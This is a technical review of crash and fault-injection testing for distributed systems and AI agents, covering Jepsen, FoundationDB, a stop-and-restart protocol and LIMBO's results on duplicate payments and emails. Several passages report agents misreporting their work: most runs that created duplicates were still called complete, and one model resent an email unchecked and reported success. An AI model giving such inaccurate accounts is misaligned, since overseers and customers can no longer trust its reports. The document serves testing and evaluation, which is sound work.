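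Netflix applied this to the request that loads its app, which involves dozens of services and hundreds of possible points of failure. An exhaustive search would have needed around 2¹⁰⁰ experiments. In one early experiment, the tool crashed a cache that holds each customer's lists of films, and the app still loaded because other services rebuilt the lists. After that, the tool crashed the cache only in combination with one of those services. It covered the remaining possibilities in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from watching videos.

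The method's original prototype covers lost messages, network splits and machines that crash and stay down, but not machines that restart. It can therefore detect a backup that fails to take over, but not a restarted machine that repeats a payment.

### Judging a history of operations

DESTINI's rules require detailed knowledge of a system's internals. Jepsen, Kyle Kingsbury's testing tool, tests a database by what its users can observe. Several client programs send reads and writes to the database while another program crashes machines, pauses them or cuts the network. Jepsen records when each operation began, when it ended and what it returned. A checker then looks for an order of the operations that explains every result under the consistency model the database is meant to provide. A common model is linearizability, in which each operation appears to take effect at a single moment between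 its start and its end.

When a write times out, the checker has to consider both that the write never happened and that it happened at any time after it began. The same uncertainty confuses agents. Suppose a register contains 1, and a client tries to write 2 but the request times out. If later reads return 1 and then 2, the history is valid, because the write may have taken effect late. If another read then returns 1, and nobody has written 1 in the meantime, the history is invalid, because no order of the operations can explain it.

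In a 2020 analysis of etcd 3.4.3, a database that many systems use for coordination, Kingsbury found no errors in ordinary reads, writes and transactions, but found that two clients could hold the same lock at once, even when every machine was healthy. A lock in etcd expires if the client holding it doesn't renew it in time, and a client that has paused may keep working without detecting that it has lost the lock.

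Jepsen needs a precise definition of correct behaviour, and it can check only the histories its tests produce. A clean result is evidence that errors are rare under the tested conditions, but it doesn't prove that there are none.

### Making a crash repeatable

A tester who finds a failure by chance may never see it again, because the operating system may schedule programs differently next time or a message may arrive a millisecond later. Deterministic simulation removes this problem by putting all such variation under the tester's control. The developers of FoundationDB, a distributed database, designed it for this kind of testing from the start. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe in *FoundationDB* how a whole cluster can run inside a single process, with a simulated network, disks and clock. One random seed determines every delay, crash and restart, so running the same version with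 the same seed reproduces the failure exactly.

FoundationDB once relied on ZooKeeper to coordinate its machines. After the developers found two bugs in ZooKeeper through fault injection, they wrote a replacement that could run inside the simulator. Zhou and colleagues report that nobody has since found a bug in the replacement in production. The simulator can test only the code that runs inside it, and only against its own version of the outside world. It missed several bugs because real operating systems guaranteed less than the developers had assumed.

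Model checking also controls the order of events, but explores the possibilities systematically instead of choosing them from a seed. At each step, a model checker lists what could happen next, including a crash, and tries each option, skipping states it has already seen. In 2004, FiSC, an early model checker for file systems, found 32 serious bugs in three widely used file systems. Mohan and colleagues point out that FiSC and its successor EXPLODE require considerable work to modify the code of the system under test.

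A real distributed system also has far too many possible orders of events to explore them all. According to *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (2015), SAMC, a model checker that can inject failures into systems such as ZooKeeper and Cassandra, uses heuristics to narrow the search. Difficulties like these may help explain why, according to ACM Queue, industry has mostly moved from formal methods to tests with fault injection.

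A mathematical proof doesn't rule out bugs in code it leaves out. Tests with CrashMonkey and ACE showed that FSCQ, a file system formally proven to recover from crashes, could lose data that a program had flushed. The bug was in an optimisation in code the proof did not cover.

### What carries over to agents

Testing with carefully placed crash points applies almost directly to agents, whose I/O points are their tool calls. A test can stop the agent before the request leaves, after the service acts, or after the reply arrives but before the harness saves it. Killing the process is enough to test these cases because the uncertainty comes from the outside service rather than the agent's own disk. Testers would need to simulate a power cut only to detect a missing flush in the harness's log.

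An independent checker is at least as important for an agent as for a database. At Netflix, Alvaro and colleagues first considered using reply status codes to judge whether requests had worked. Some services returned a success code even when the customer saw an error, so the team used reports from customers' devices instead. An agent's claim that it has finished is no more reliable. Xu therefore had the test's target service record effects in its own database, separate from the log of the agent runtime being tested. The rack bug in HDFS suggests that the check must also wait until nothing is in progress, because a double charge looks like a single one if the check runs before a late commit arrives.

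Crash tests of AI agents are only partly repeatable. A tester can give every run the same starting data, clock and delays, but the model may still act differently after each restart. Xu avoided this by recording 96 model responses in advance and replaying them in every configuration, so any difference in the results comes from the safeguards. But no model decides what to do after the crash, so such a test measures the runtime and not the agent's judgement.

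If the model makes its own choices, the test has to run many times from the same crash point, because one successful recovery is weak evidence. An agent that fails 26% of the time would still recover correctly in all of ten independent runs about one time in 20. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence takes around 300 runs without a failure. By contrast, running an ordinary program again in a deterministic simulator with the same seed would add no information.

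The crash point can also shift between runs. A crash set for "after the third tool call" may come just after the charge to B in one run and just after a harmless lookup in another. Tying the crash to an outside event, such as the payment service recording B's charge, makes the runs easier to compare. Exhaustive testing is harder to adapt, because ACE could list every combination of a few file operations, but an agent's requests can take any form.

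Defining correct behaviour is a bigger problem. A database has guarantees that a checker can test, but an agent's specification is often a sentence of English. With "Charge the three customers, open a ticket and email a summary", it is unclear whether the agent should open the ticket if one of the charges fails. Whoever writes the test has to decide this in advance. Testers of conventional systems have faced a milder form of this problem. Pillai and colleagues found no documented crash guarantees for Git, so they tested what an ordinary user would expect. Mohan and colleagues asked file-system developers what guarantees their systems were meant to provide, which led some developers to document them for the first time.

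Finally, a tester can restore a disk from a copy but can't take back an email or a payment. Netflix had a similar problem when it wanted to replay customers' requests, because repeating a request could change the state of its services. It instead treated new requests that used the same set of services as repeats of one another. That works with millions of similar requests a day, but an agent's tasks are seldom that similar.

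Tests of agents therefore mostly use simulated services, which a tester can reset after each run. Some tests, such as *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), only change or withhold the tools' replies and never kill the agent. Simulated services have the same weakness as FoundationDB's simulator. If the simulated payment service keeps idempotency keys forever and the real one deletes them after a day, an agent can pass every test and still charge B twice.

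## How do you build a stop-and-restart test for an agent?

A stop-and-restart test begins with a claim to check. Jarmak recommends writing it down before the first kill, including the failure, the effect at risk, what the agent should do next and how the tester will measure it. For the billing example, the claim might be that if the harness dies just after the payment service charges B, the restarted agent finishes the job without charging B again. A vaguer claim, such as "the agent recovers from crashes", would fit almost any result.

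### Choosing the task

The task needs several writes, so that the restarted agent has to work out which ones took effect. The billing task has five: three charges, a ticket and an email. The mix is useful because an agent can refund a charge but can't take back an email.

The instructions must stay the same in every run, and even small additions matter. Li ends each instruction with a sentence asking that every action happen exactly once, and removes it in one experiment to measure how much of the agents' caution depends on it. To learn how an agent behaves in ordinary use, a tester should leave such reminders out, or test with and without them.

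Before stopping an agent mid-task, the tester should check that it can complete the task uninterrupted. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a study of fault-injection tests, injected a fault into a task only if the same model had first completed that task without one. If an agent can't bill three customers without interruption, its failure after a restart is little evidence about recovery. The tester also needs more than one uninterrupted run to see how often the agent fails without a crash. An agent that forgets the summary email in two of 20 uninterrupted runs will probably forget it about as often after a crash, and the tester shouldn't attribute those failures to the crash.

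### Placing the crash points

Killing the agent at random moments is easy but inefficient. Suppose a run takes ten minutes, and each of the five writes leaves a gap of 0.1 seconds between the service acting and the harness saving the reply. The gaps add up to 0.5 seconds out of 600, so a random kill hits one about 0.08% of the time. A tester would need about 3,600 runs, or 25 days of continuous running, for a 95% chance of hitting a gap at least once.

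A fixed delay, such as two seconds into each step, is not much better, because steps vary in length. Jarmak ties the kill to a named event instead. One way to do this is to put a small proxy program between the harness and the payment service. When the request to charge B reaches the proxy, the tester can choose among three crash points:

1. **Before the effect.** The proxy discards the request, and the tester kills the agent.
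2. **After the effect, before the save.** The proxy forwards the request, waits for the service to record the charge and withholds the reply. The tester then kills the agent.
3. **After the save.** The proxy passes the reply back, and the tester kills the agent once the harness has saved it.

Jarmak's finer division adds two points at which to kill the agent. The more useful is while the request is in flight, because a kill there can produce a late commit. The proxy can cause a late commit by holding the request until the restarted agent has looked for the charge, then forwarding it.

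*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), which tests whether a new worker process can decide what may continue, used three similar kill points. In one database task, the new worker never let the workflow continue if the kill came before the change took effect or between the change and the save. It let the workflow continue in all five runs in which the old worker had saved a record of its success. This is safe, but the workflow stalls if the change went through and the old worker was killed before saving that record.

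If the harness saves its progress at a few known places, the tester can test a stop at each one. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) does this for a two-step workflow that writes to storage five times, killing the process once after each write.

A test that really kills a worker can still miss an important case, a crash during an external side effect. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) reports a test that killed a worker while it waited for a reply. The operating system confirmed the kill, and a new worker completed the task once, but the paper states that the test does not cover a crash during a side effect.

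### Killing the process

On Linux, the tester can stop the agent with SIGKILL, a signal that ends a process immediately. The tester also has to kill any helper processes the agent started, because one of them might otherwise finish the charge after the agent has stopped. Planned stops, which begin with a termination signal, should be tested in separate runs.

Afterwards, the exit status should confirm that the signal ended the process. If the step finished normally before the signal arrived, Jarmak treats the trial as invalid. Counting it as a successful recovery would make the agent look safer than it is.

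Shi (2026), in *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment*, gives a full example of such a protocol. Shi tested Codetrip, a service that tells coding agents where a function's code is and what calls it. After an edit, Codetrip updates several data stores in turn, so a crash partway through could leave it combining new code with old information about it. Each trial had five steps:

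1. Start the server and check that it describes the old code correctly.
2. Rename a function and flush the edit to disk.
3. Pause the server at one of five points in its update, and wait for a signal that it has got there.
4. Send SIGKILL and restart the server on the same data.
5. Ask about the function again, and compare the answer with one from an index built from scratch.

A trial passed only if the signal had ended the server and the restarted server gave the same answer as the fresh index. Shi ran 30 trials at each of the five points on each of two code repositories, and all 300 passed. Typical recovery times ranged from 77 to 131 milliseconds.

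Shi excluded one more trial. The server had recovered, but the disk was nearly full and the comparison index failed to build. Shi reported this and reran the trial. Testers should set exclusion rules in advance, because it is tempting to blame the equipment for an awkward failure.

Shi's protocol is well suited to testing agents, but its result doesn't apply to them, because Shi killed a tool server and no language model had to decide what to do next. The result is also limited because all 300 trials used the same kind of edit and Shi developed both Codetrip and the test.

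### Restarting under a stated condition

What the new process receives can matter as much as where the old one died, so every result should state the restart condition.

| Restart condition | What the new process receives |
|---|---|
| Same session | The saved conversation and the latest checkpoint |
| Older checkpoint | The saved state from before some of the completed writes |
| Summary only | A new conversation with a short account of the work so far |
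| Nothing | The original instructions |

The agent has the same tools in all four conditions. The tester also has to decide whether to keep the working files after the stop and when the summary is written. The timing matters because a summary written before the charge to B can't include that charge.

The test program knows whether B has paid, but it must not pass this information to the agent. A restart message that includes it would give the agent help it wouldn't have in real use. Jarmak suggests checking for such leaks with a deliberately naive agent that starts over without looking anything up. This agent should create duplicate charges whenever it is killed after a charge. If it doesn't, the test may be leaking information, hiding effects or killing the agent in the wrong place.

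Jarmak also describes a shorter procedure for coding agents, the *crash check*. The tester picks the workflow whose failure midway would do the most harm, stops it after several steps and deletes nothing. A replacement should be able to tell from the saved records alone which steps are complete, which remain and which are uncertain. The tester then takes the most dangerous side effect in the workflow, gives it an idempotency key and kills the agent after the effect happens but before it is recorded.

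The crash check has few published results so far. One of Jarmak's runs passed all 13 checks, but Jarmak points out that this covers one kill in one configuration. Jarmak also planned to compare several workflow engines but never ran the comparison.

Some runs should include a second kill during the recovery. Jarmak cites a study by Vogel and colleagues (2024) in which successive failures in data-processing systems had different effects. An agent that survives one restart could, for example, find two conflicting sets of notes after the second.

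### Paired worlds

The first two crash points give two test cases that differ only in whether B has paid. To rule out other differences, the tester can copy the agent's saved state when the request reaches the proxy, then restart the agent from that copy in both cases.

Pairs expose agents that follow a fixed habit. An agent that always repeats an unconfirmed charge, or one that never does, is right in only one world of each pair, and getting half of the runs right can look like moderate skill. If the tester passes a pair only when the agent handles both worlds correctly, both of these agents score zero, while an agent that looks up B's charges can pass.

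Li pairs timeouts in a similar way. The error message is byte-for-byte identical in both worlds, and the simulated clock advances by the same amount.

### Grading against a ledger

The payment service, ticket system and mail server should each record every effect of the agent's requests in a log that the agent cannot see, though it can still use the ordinary lookup tools. Grading starts after the agent has finished and the services have processed any outstanding requests. A run fails if the agent is still waiting for a stale lock when the time limit runs out.

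The grader should compare the whole final state with what the task required, not just look for repeated entries in the ledger. Trofimov and Novikov point out that some harm involves no repetition.

For each required effect *j*, let *rⱼ* be the number of times it should happen, *xⱼ* the number of times it happened during the run, and *ℓⱼ* the number still in place at the end. Let *u* be the number of harmful changes to records unrelated to the task. The definitions of task success and exactly-once success below are Li's, and the other definitions use the same counts.

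| Measure for one run | Definition |
|---|---|
| Task success | *ℓⱼ* ≥ *rⱼ* for every *j*, and *u* = 0 |
| Exactly-once success | Task success, and *xⱼ* ≤ *rⱼ* for every *j* |
| Duplicates, *D* | Σ max(0, *xⱼ* − *rⱼ*) |
| Omissions, *M* | Σ max(0, *rⱼ* − *ℓⱼ*) |
| Damage left at the end, *L* | *M* + Σ max(0, *ℓⱼ* − *rⱼ*) + *u* |
| Abandoned resources | Number of locks and paid resources from the old process that have no owner at the end |
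| Overclaim | The agent reports that the task is complete, but *L* > 0 |
| Cost of repeated work | (cost before the kill + cost after it) / cost of an uninterrupted run − 1 |

The *duplicate rate* is the share of runs with *D* > 0, and the *omission rate* is the share with *M* > 0. If an agent uses 40,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) before the kill and 70,000 after it, and a typical uninterrupted run uses 90,000, then the repeated work is 110,000 / 90,000 − 1, or about 22% of a typical uninterrupted run.

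Here are four ways the billing task could end after a kill during the charge to B:

| What happened | Task success | Exactly-once success | *D* | *M* | *L* | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B paid twice, and the agent refunded one charge and reported success | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| B paid twice, and the agent reported success | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| B never paid, and the agent reported success | No | No | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
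| B had paid, but the agent could not confirm it, so it charged C and left the ticket and email to a person | No | No | 0 | 2 | 2 | No |

Task success is a poor measure of recovery because it doesn't count the extra $100 in the second run. In the fourth run, the agent may have done the safest thing it could, even though the result looks bad on most measures. Testers should therefore also report how often the agent handed work to a person, and whether a lookup could have settled the question.

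The first run ends in the same state as a perfect one, but under Li's rule it still counts as a duplicate. B had $100 less until the refund arrived and might have paid an overdraft fee. An agent can also refund only the duplicates it notices, and a second email can't be undone. If the test counted only what remained at the end, an agent that often charges people twice and usually refunds them would look as safe as one that never charges anyone twice. An overclaim measure based on *L* also misses the first run, so a stricter version would also count any report that leaves out a refunded duplicate.

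### How many runs?

Testing five writes at three crash points under three restart conditions, with 20 repetitions of each combination, takes 5 × 3 × 3 × 20 = 900 runs. Adding the fourth restart condition brings the total to 1,200. At ten minutes each, 900 runs take 150 hours, though many can run in parallel. The 900 runs include 300 pairs of worlds, because two of the three crash points form a pair.

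Even then, each combination has only 20 runs. If an agent creates a duplicate with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no duplicates in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest duplicate rate that is still plausible after *n* runs without a duplicate, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Runs without a duplicate | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
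| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |

Shi's 300 trials without a failure are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1% overall, but up to 9.5% at any one kill point in one repository, where there were only 30 trials. For zero failures in 30 trials, He and colleagues give an upper limit of 11% because they use a two-sided interval.

Combining all the runs can hide a weak spot. Suppose an agent is perfect in 44 of the 45 combinations but creates duplicates 14% of the time in the last one. There is still about a 5% chance that all 900 runs come out clean. To get the limit down to 1% in every combination, the tester would need 45 × 300 = 13,500 runs. The tester can use fewer runs by starting with a few in every combination and then concentrating on the combinations that matter most, such as a kill just after a payment.

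Comparisons between agents need large samples too. If one agent creates duplicates in two of 20 runs and another in six of 20, the difference may be due to chance, because two equally safe agents would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time.

These figures assume independent runs. Twenty runs with the same customers, amounts and wording share any quirks of that task, so the tester should vary those details between runs.

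### Where existing fault injectors act

Many tools inject faults into agents, but most leave the agent running and measure whether it completes the task.

AgentChaos, by Tan and colleagues (2026), alters the replies an agent receives from its language model. It has 65 fault settings and measures the drop in the share of tasks solved on the first attempt, which was up to 50 percentage points. According to AgentChaos's documentation, cut-off and empty replies can do more harm than more severe faults because the error spreads without warning.

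In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interfered with the messages between cooperating agents in more than 29,000 runs. They checked whether each fault had reached its target and analysed only the 15,882 that had. Of the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem.

Other testing tools change the responses an agent gets from its tools. In ReliabilityBench, Gupta's fault injector simulates a "recoverable" fault, such as a timeout, by returning an error without running the tool. The action never happened, so trying again is always safe. One type of agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults in this test, but that score doesn't measure whether it would check that a payment had failed before repeating it.

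*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) based its mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 public repositories of tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect agents to tools. Its fault injector can also return an error without contacting the tool. Across 450 runs with faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A language model gave the scores, and the researchers did not count duplicate effects.

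*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records a run, changes one tool reply and replays the rest from the recording until the agent does something different, which makes it easy to see what the fault changed. The five agents tested each passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios. Adding automatic retries raised the weakest agent's pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten. Retrying helps when the tool looks up a fact, but if the timeout had followed a successful charge, retrying would have charged the customer again.

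| Where the fault acts | Source | Example of a fault | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replies | AgentChaos | The reply stops partway through | Tasks solved on the first attempt |
| Messages between agents | Zhou and colleagues | A message never arrives | Task success |
| Tool replies | Gupta | The tool reports a timeout | Correct final state |
| Tool replies | Iannillo and colleagues | The tool returns an error | Scores from a language model |
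| Tool replies | Mazumder and Lia | One reply contains old data | How the agent handles the fault |
| The service | Li | The charge succeeds, but the reply disappears | Hidden ledger of effects |
| A tool server's process | Shi | SIGKILL during an update | Match with a fresh index |

Some tools cover several of these places. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes one that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, but not into the process. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses 275 controlled runs to test whether people or programs can diagnose a fault from an agent's logs, not whether the agent recovers safely. Developers sometimes build process kills into their own software. According to Bernstein's *Chaos engineering*, the Bernstein program for coordinating agents has a testing command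 that covers an agent dying mid-task.

Li reviewed earlier tools in this field, including AgentChaos, AgentCheck and ReliabilityBench, and found that none tracks whether a failed write actually took effect. They can show that an agent copes with errors, but an agent that finishes every task but charges some customers twice could score very well.

### What a failed run proves

If the restarted agent charges B again, it may have ignored clear evidence that B had paid, or it may never have seen any. He et al. studied this problem in 1,191 runs with injected faults, but they did not kill any agents.

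In one of their tests, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a reservation when it had not. The agent could discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs:

- in 57 of them, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation;
- in 27, it saw the reservation only after relying on the report;
- in 17, it saw the reservation first.

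Only the last 17 show agents relying on a false report despite having the evidence against it. Two of the five models relied on the report every time, but one never reread the reservation, while the other usually reread it too late.

A crash test should therefore log when the restarted agent looked up B's charge and what the lookup returned. If the agent never checked, a better restart message might help. If it checked but the service had not yet updated its records, the problem is with the service.

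He and colleagues also used a fault only if they could show that some permitted sequence of actions would reveal it in time. The equivalent for a crash test is a short script that recovers correctly using only the agent's tools. If no script can determine whether B has paid, the grader should expect the agent to hand the case to a person.

The wording an agent is given can change the result. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, the number of agents that reread it fell from 61 to 18 out of 115, and the number that relied on the false report rose from 76 to all 115. A restart message such as "check what has already been done" could act as a similar cue, so testers should publish the exact message they used.

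He and colleagues distinguish *prevention* (avoiding the error), *revision* (no longer believing it) and *repair* (undoing its effects). An agent can do one without the others. Of the 27 agents that saw the reservation too late, 26 no longer stood by the false report at the end, but this revision did not change the booking. In a crash test, the number of duplicates measures prevention, the final report shows whether the agent revised its belief, and the damage left at the end measures how much still needs repair.

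Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for a ledger. He and colleagues compared several automated methods with human reviewers. Two methods based on language models were fairly good at spotting runs where the agent had relied on the false information, but they found the exact step where this began only about half the time. One of them also wrongly flagged 16 of the 20 runs where the agent had not been fooled.

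## Do agents repeat an action when they cannot see whether it worked?

Agents often repeat an action when they cannot see whether it worked, and the rate depends mainly on whether a lookup would show what happened. Most of the evidence comes from LIMBO, Li's benchmark for testing whether the model, the harness or the outside service determines if an action happens exactly once. Across 25,930 runs, the leading models almost never repeated an action that had worked when only the reply was lost, but they repeated actions more than half the time when the original request was still in flight.

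LIMBO and most other tests of this question hide or garble the reply to one request without killing the agent. The agent therefore keeps its conversation, including the record of having sent that request. A restarted agent may have lost that record, so some of these results probably overstate how well it would do.

### How LIMBO works

LIMBO simulates six services: social media, billing, tickets, email, a database and software deployment. They differ in how easily an agent can resolve uncertainty about whether an action worked. Billing accepts an idempotency key and lists new charges immediately. Email accepts no key, and a sent message can take two minutes to appear in the sent folder. One social platform offers no way to look up posts. The agent can also wait or ask a simulated operator. The operator checks what happened to every request that returned an error and answers after 15 simulated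 minutes.

There are twelve types of task, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and emailing the finance team. In each faulty run, Li attaches one of twelve faults to a particular write:

| Fault | What the agent sees | What really happens |
|---|---|---|
| Lost request | Timeout | Nothing |
| Lost reply | Timeout | The action takes effect |
| Late commit (two versions) | Timeout | The action takes effect after 90 seconds, or after 40 seconds to two hours |
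| Server error (two versions) | Error 500 | Nothing, or the action takes effect |
| Partial batch | Timeout | The first half of the batch takes effect |
| Double delivery | Success | The action takes effect twice |
| Clear refusal (four versions) | An error such as "too many requests" | Nothing |

Li tested nine models from five companies in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Most runs used a minimal harness, and some used a production harness (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes or Codex CLI). A program, rather than a language model, graded every run using the hidden ledger.

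Li checked whether agents could tell from the fault itself if the timed-out action had taken effect, by comparing pairs of runs that differed only in that respect. The agent's first step after the timeout was the same in 87% of pairs, compared with 82% for two runs of an identical case, so the agents could not tell.

### When a lookup can settle the question

When a reply was lost, the six leading models created a duplicate in only 0.5% of runs. They usually checked whether the action had worked before acting again. In the billing example, an agent that did this would find B's charge and move on to C.

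Despite this caution, the agents completed the task in 99% of the cases where the request had never run, and created a duplicate in 0.6% of them.

The type of error made a difference, though. The same six models created duplicates in 8% of runs when the service carried out the action but returned a server error, which looks more like a failure than a timeout does. Two weaker models, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini, created duplicates in 18% of runs after a lost reply and 47% after a misleading server error. In one of these runs, GPT-5.4 mini tried to email a release announcement, received error 500, sent the email again without checking and reported success.

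The instructions also helped prevent duplicates. When Li removed the sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once, the duplicate rate across six models rose from 12% to 22% on faults where the agent could look up whether the action had worked. Most of the increase came from the weaker models, whose rate rose from 29% to 51%, while the rate for the leading models rose from 4% to 7%. An ordinary user who asks an agent to bill three customers is unlikely to add such a sentence.

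### When a lookup comes too early

The same six leading models created duplicates in 56% of runs with a late commit and 74% of runs with double delivery. The first column of figures below combines lost replies, misleading server errors and partial batches. In all three cases, a lookup could show which actions had gone through.

| Model | Lookup can settle it | Late commit | Double delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
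| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% |

GPT-4.1 completed only 87% of its planned runs, so Li left it out of the combined figures. The late-commit figures have wide 95% intervals, from 13% to 42% for GPT-6 Astra and from 51% to 82% for Claude Opus 5.5.

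When a request committed late, the agents did what had worked for lost replies, but they looked up the result too early to see the commit. Of 297 runs in which the agent resent the request within a minute, 69% ended with a duplicate.

Agents that waited longer did even worse, and all 123 that waited at least a minute before resending created a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services with slow lookups and had waited for the documented delay, but counted it from the wrong moment. Suppose an email request times out, and the service sends the email 90 seconds after the request. The email appears in the sent folder 120 seconds later, 210 seconds after the request. An agent that waits 120 seconds from the timeout, instead of from when the email was sent, checks too early, doesn't find the email and sends it again.

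Agents that never sent the request again did much better, with one duplicate in 84 runs. For example, GPT-6 Astra looked for a missing LinkedIn post and then asked the operator instead of posting again.

Double delivery is different because the agent sees no error and so has no reason to check anything. Only a key attached to the first request can prevent the duplicate. This explains why eight of the nine models had almost the same rate.

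A lookup can even lead to more duplicates if the agent trusts it too much. When the write accepted no key, the leading models created duplicates in about 30% of runs if the service offered a lookup, but in only 13% if it didn't. Without a lookup, they asked the operator in 87% of runs. This comparison overstates the benefit of asking, however, because LIMBO's operator always knows the answer.

### Does the model or the service matter more?

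Li fitted a statistical model to the duplicates and divided the explained variation among the AI model, the type of fault and the service's contract. The contract covers what the service offers, such as idempotency keys and reliable lookups.

The AI model accounted for 53% of the explained variation on faults that a lookup could settle, and the contract accounted for 30%. For late commits and double delivery, the contract accounted for 81% and the AI model for 8%. Li separated these two groups of faults after planning the study. The original analysis combined all the faults and attributed 36% to the contract and 9% to the AI model, which hid how much these shares depended on the fault.

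An experiment by Li gives stronger evidence that the contract matters. Li let every non-idempotent write accept an idempotency key, described the option in the tool documentation and changed nothing else. The duplicate rate across four models fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Duplicates with few keys | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | 9% | 4% |
| Server error after the action took effect | 21% | 6% |
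| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Partial batch | 25% | 0% |
| Double delivery | 74% | 7% |

The agents used keys in 98% of runs without being told to. Most of the remaining late-commit duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key and added one only when they retried. Of the 56 retries where this happened, 68% created a duplicate, compared with none of the 432 retries that reused the original key.

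The harness made little difference to the duplicate rate, which was 26% in the minimal harness and 27% to 30% in the three production harnesses with the same models. When Li ran GPT-5.6 Sol in all four harnesses with keys on every write, there were no duplicates.

### Waiting, retrying and guarding

To test waiting, Li used software that delayed each retry by a set time plus any lookup delay, then checked again. The table shows the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once.

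| Policy | Request lands after 90 seconds | Request lands after 40 seconds to two hours | Average simulated time in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, no waiting rule | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

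When the delay was short and predictable, waiting worked better than using keys, because agents sometimes forgot to attach a key to the first request. When delays were unpredictable, even an hour of waiting worked less well than keys, and the average run took about 50 minutes.

Many client libraries automatically resend a failed request before any error reaches the model. When Li added this behaviour, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%, because every lost reply led to a duplicate.

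Li also built a guard that checks whether an action has already happened before letting the agent repeat it, and attaches keys where the service accepts them. The guard raised exactly-once success for MAI-Code-1.1-Flash from 59% to 76%, but hardly helped the stronger models, which already checked. For GPT-6 Sol, it increased duplicates after late commits from 50% to 71%. The model asked the operator less often once it was told that the guard would check before any repeat, but the guard's lookup couldn't detect a request in flight either.

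*FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) tested a similar problem with payments that have not yet settled. An online shop's agent has to decide whether to ship an order, refund it or charge again while the shop's records disagree. One tool reliably reports the payment's true status, but it returns "unknown" until the payment has settled or failed. In one case, the agent takes over after 120 seconds, but the payment settles only after 300. If the agent charges again with a new key in the meantime, the customer pays twice.

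The language models in this test inferred, without being told, that they should wait for a final status before doing anything irreversible. They chose exactly the right outcome about as often as a hand-written program that always waited, but lost about twice as much money. Sharma could evaluate only three models, on a subset of the tasks. Still, the result suggests that agents handle a late payment better if the service reports "unknown" instead of returning an empty list, which an agent can mistake for proof that nothing happened.

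### What the agents reported

LIMBO agents created at least one duplicate in 1,279 runs of the main experiment, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of those runs. The report form had a space for actions with uncertain outcomes, but agents also left it empty in 80% of the runs with duplicates.

The agents showed no sign of being more careful with actions they could not undo. After an unclear result, they resent an email or reposted a comment without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible actions. The difference may be due to chance.

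### Choosing a key and deciding to retry

Two earlier projects suggested that agents need help from the service. Li describes *Did It Happen?* by Shengyao Sun (2026), which gave five models identical timeouts whether or not the action had taken effect. According to Li, the models retried blindly about half the time unless they could check the status or had a stable key. Li also cites *IdempotencyBench* by Sanjana Gopnal Swamy (2026), which found that keys help only if they stay the same across retries. Li says its published results come from scripted agents, so they show what retry rules do but not what a language model would choose.

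*RetryBench* looks more closely at a single choice. In its first study, the prompt describes a request that timed out but might still go through, and a lookup that found nothing. It includes the original key and states that the service will ignore a repeat with the same key. The model can retry with or without a key, wait, stop or leave the case unresolved. The right answer is to retry with the original key.

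The researchers then added a second, invalid key to the prompt and varied how they described it. The wording strongly affected the decisions of GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of three OpenAI models. Each row below covers 40 decisions.

| Description of the extra key | Used the original key | Used the wrong key | Did not retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra key | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| "Candidate recovery key" | 10 | 11 | 19 |
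| "Alternative key string" | 39 | 0 | 1 |
| "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)" | 22 | 0 | 18 |

Other wordings gave a similar result. Luna used the original key in 27 of 120 decisions when the prompt called the extra key a possible, potential or proposed recovery key, and in 113 of 120 when it used neutral descriptions. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the original key every time with the first set of wordings. All three models answered with reasoning turned off, and the test used only four software tasks, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But a restarted agent could easily face the same choice, since its logs may contain keys from several requests.

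The second study offered no key and gave the models much less information. In total, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 chose to retry in 648 of 768 decisions (84%). They retried 17 to 27 percentage points less often when "retry" was the first option listed. The models were not told that the original request could still go through, so *RetryBench* does not count these retries as mistakes. The two studies together cover 1,728 decisions.

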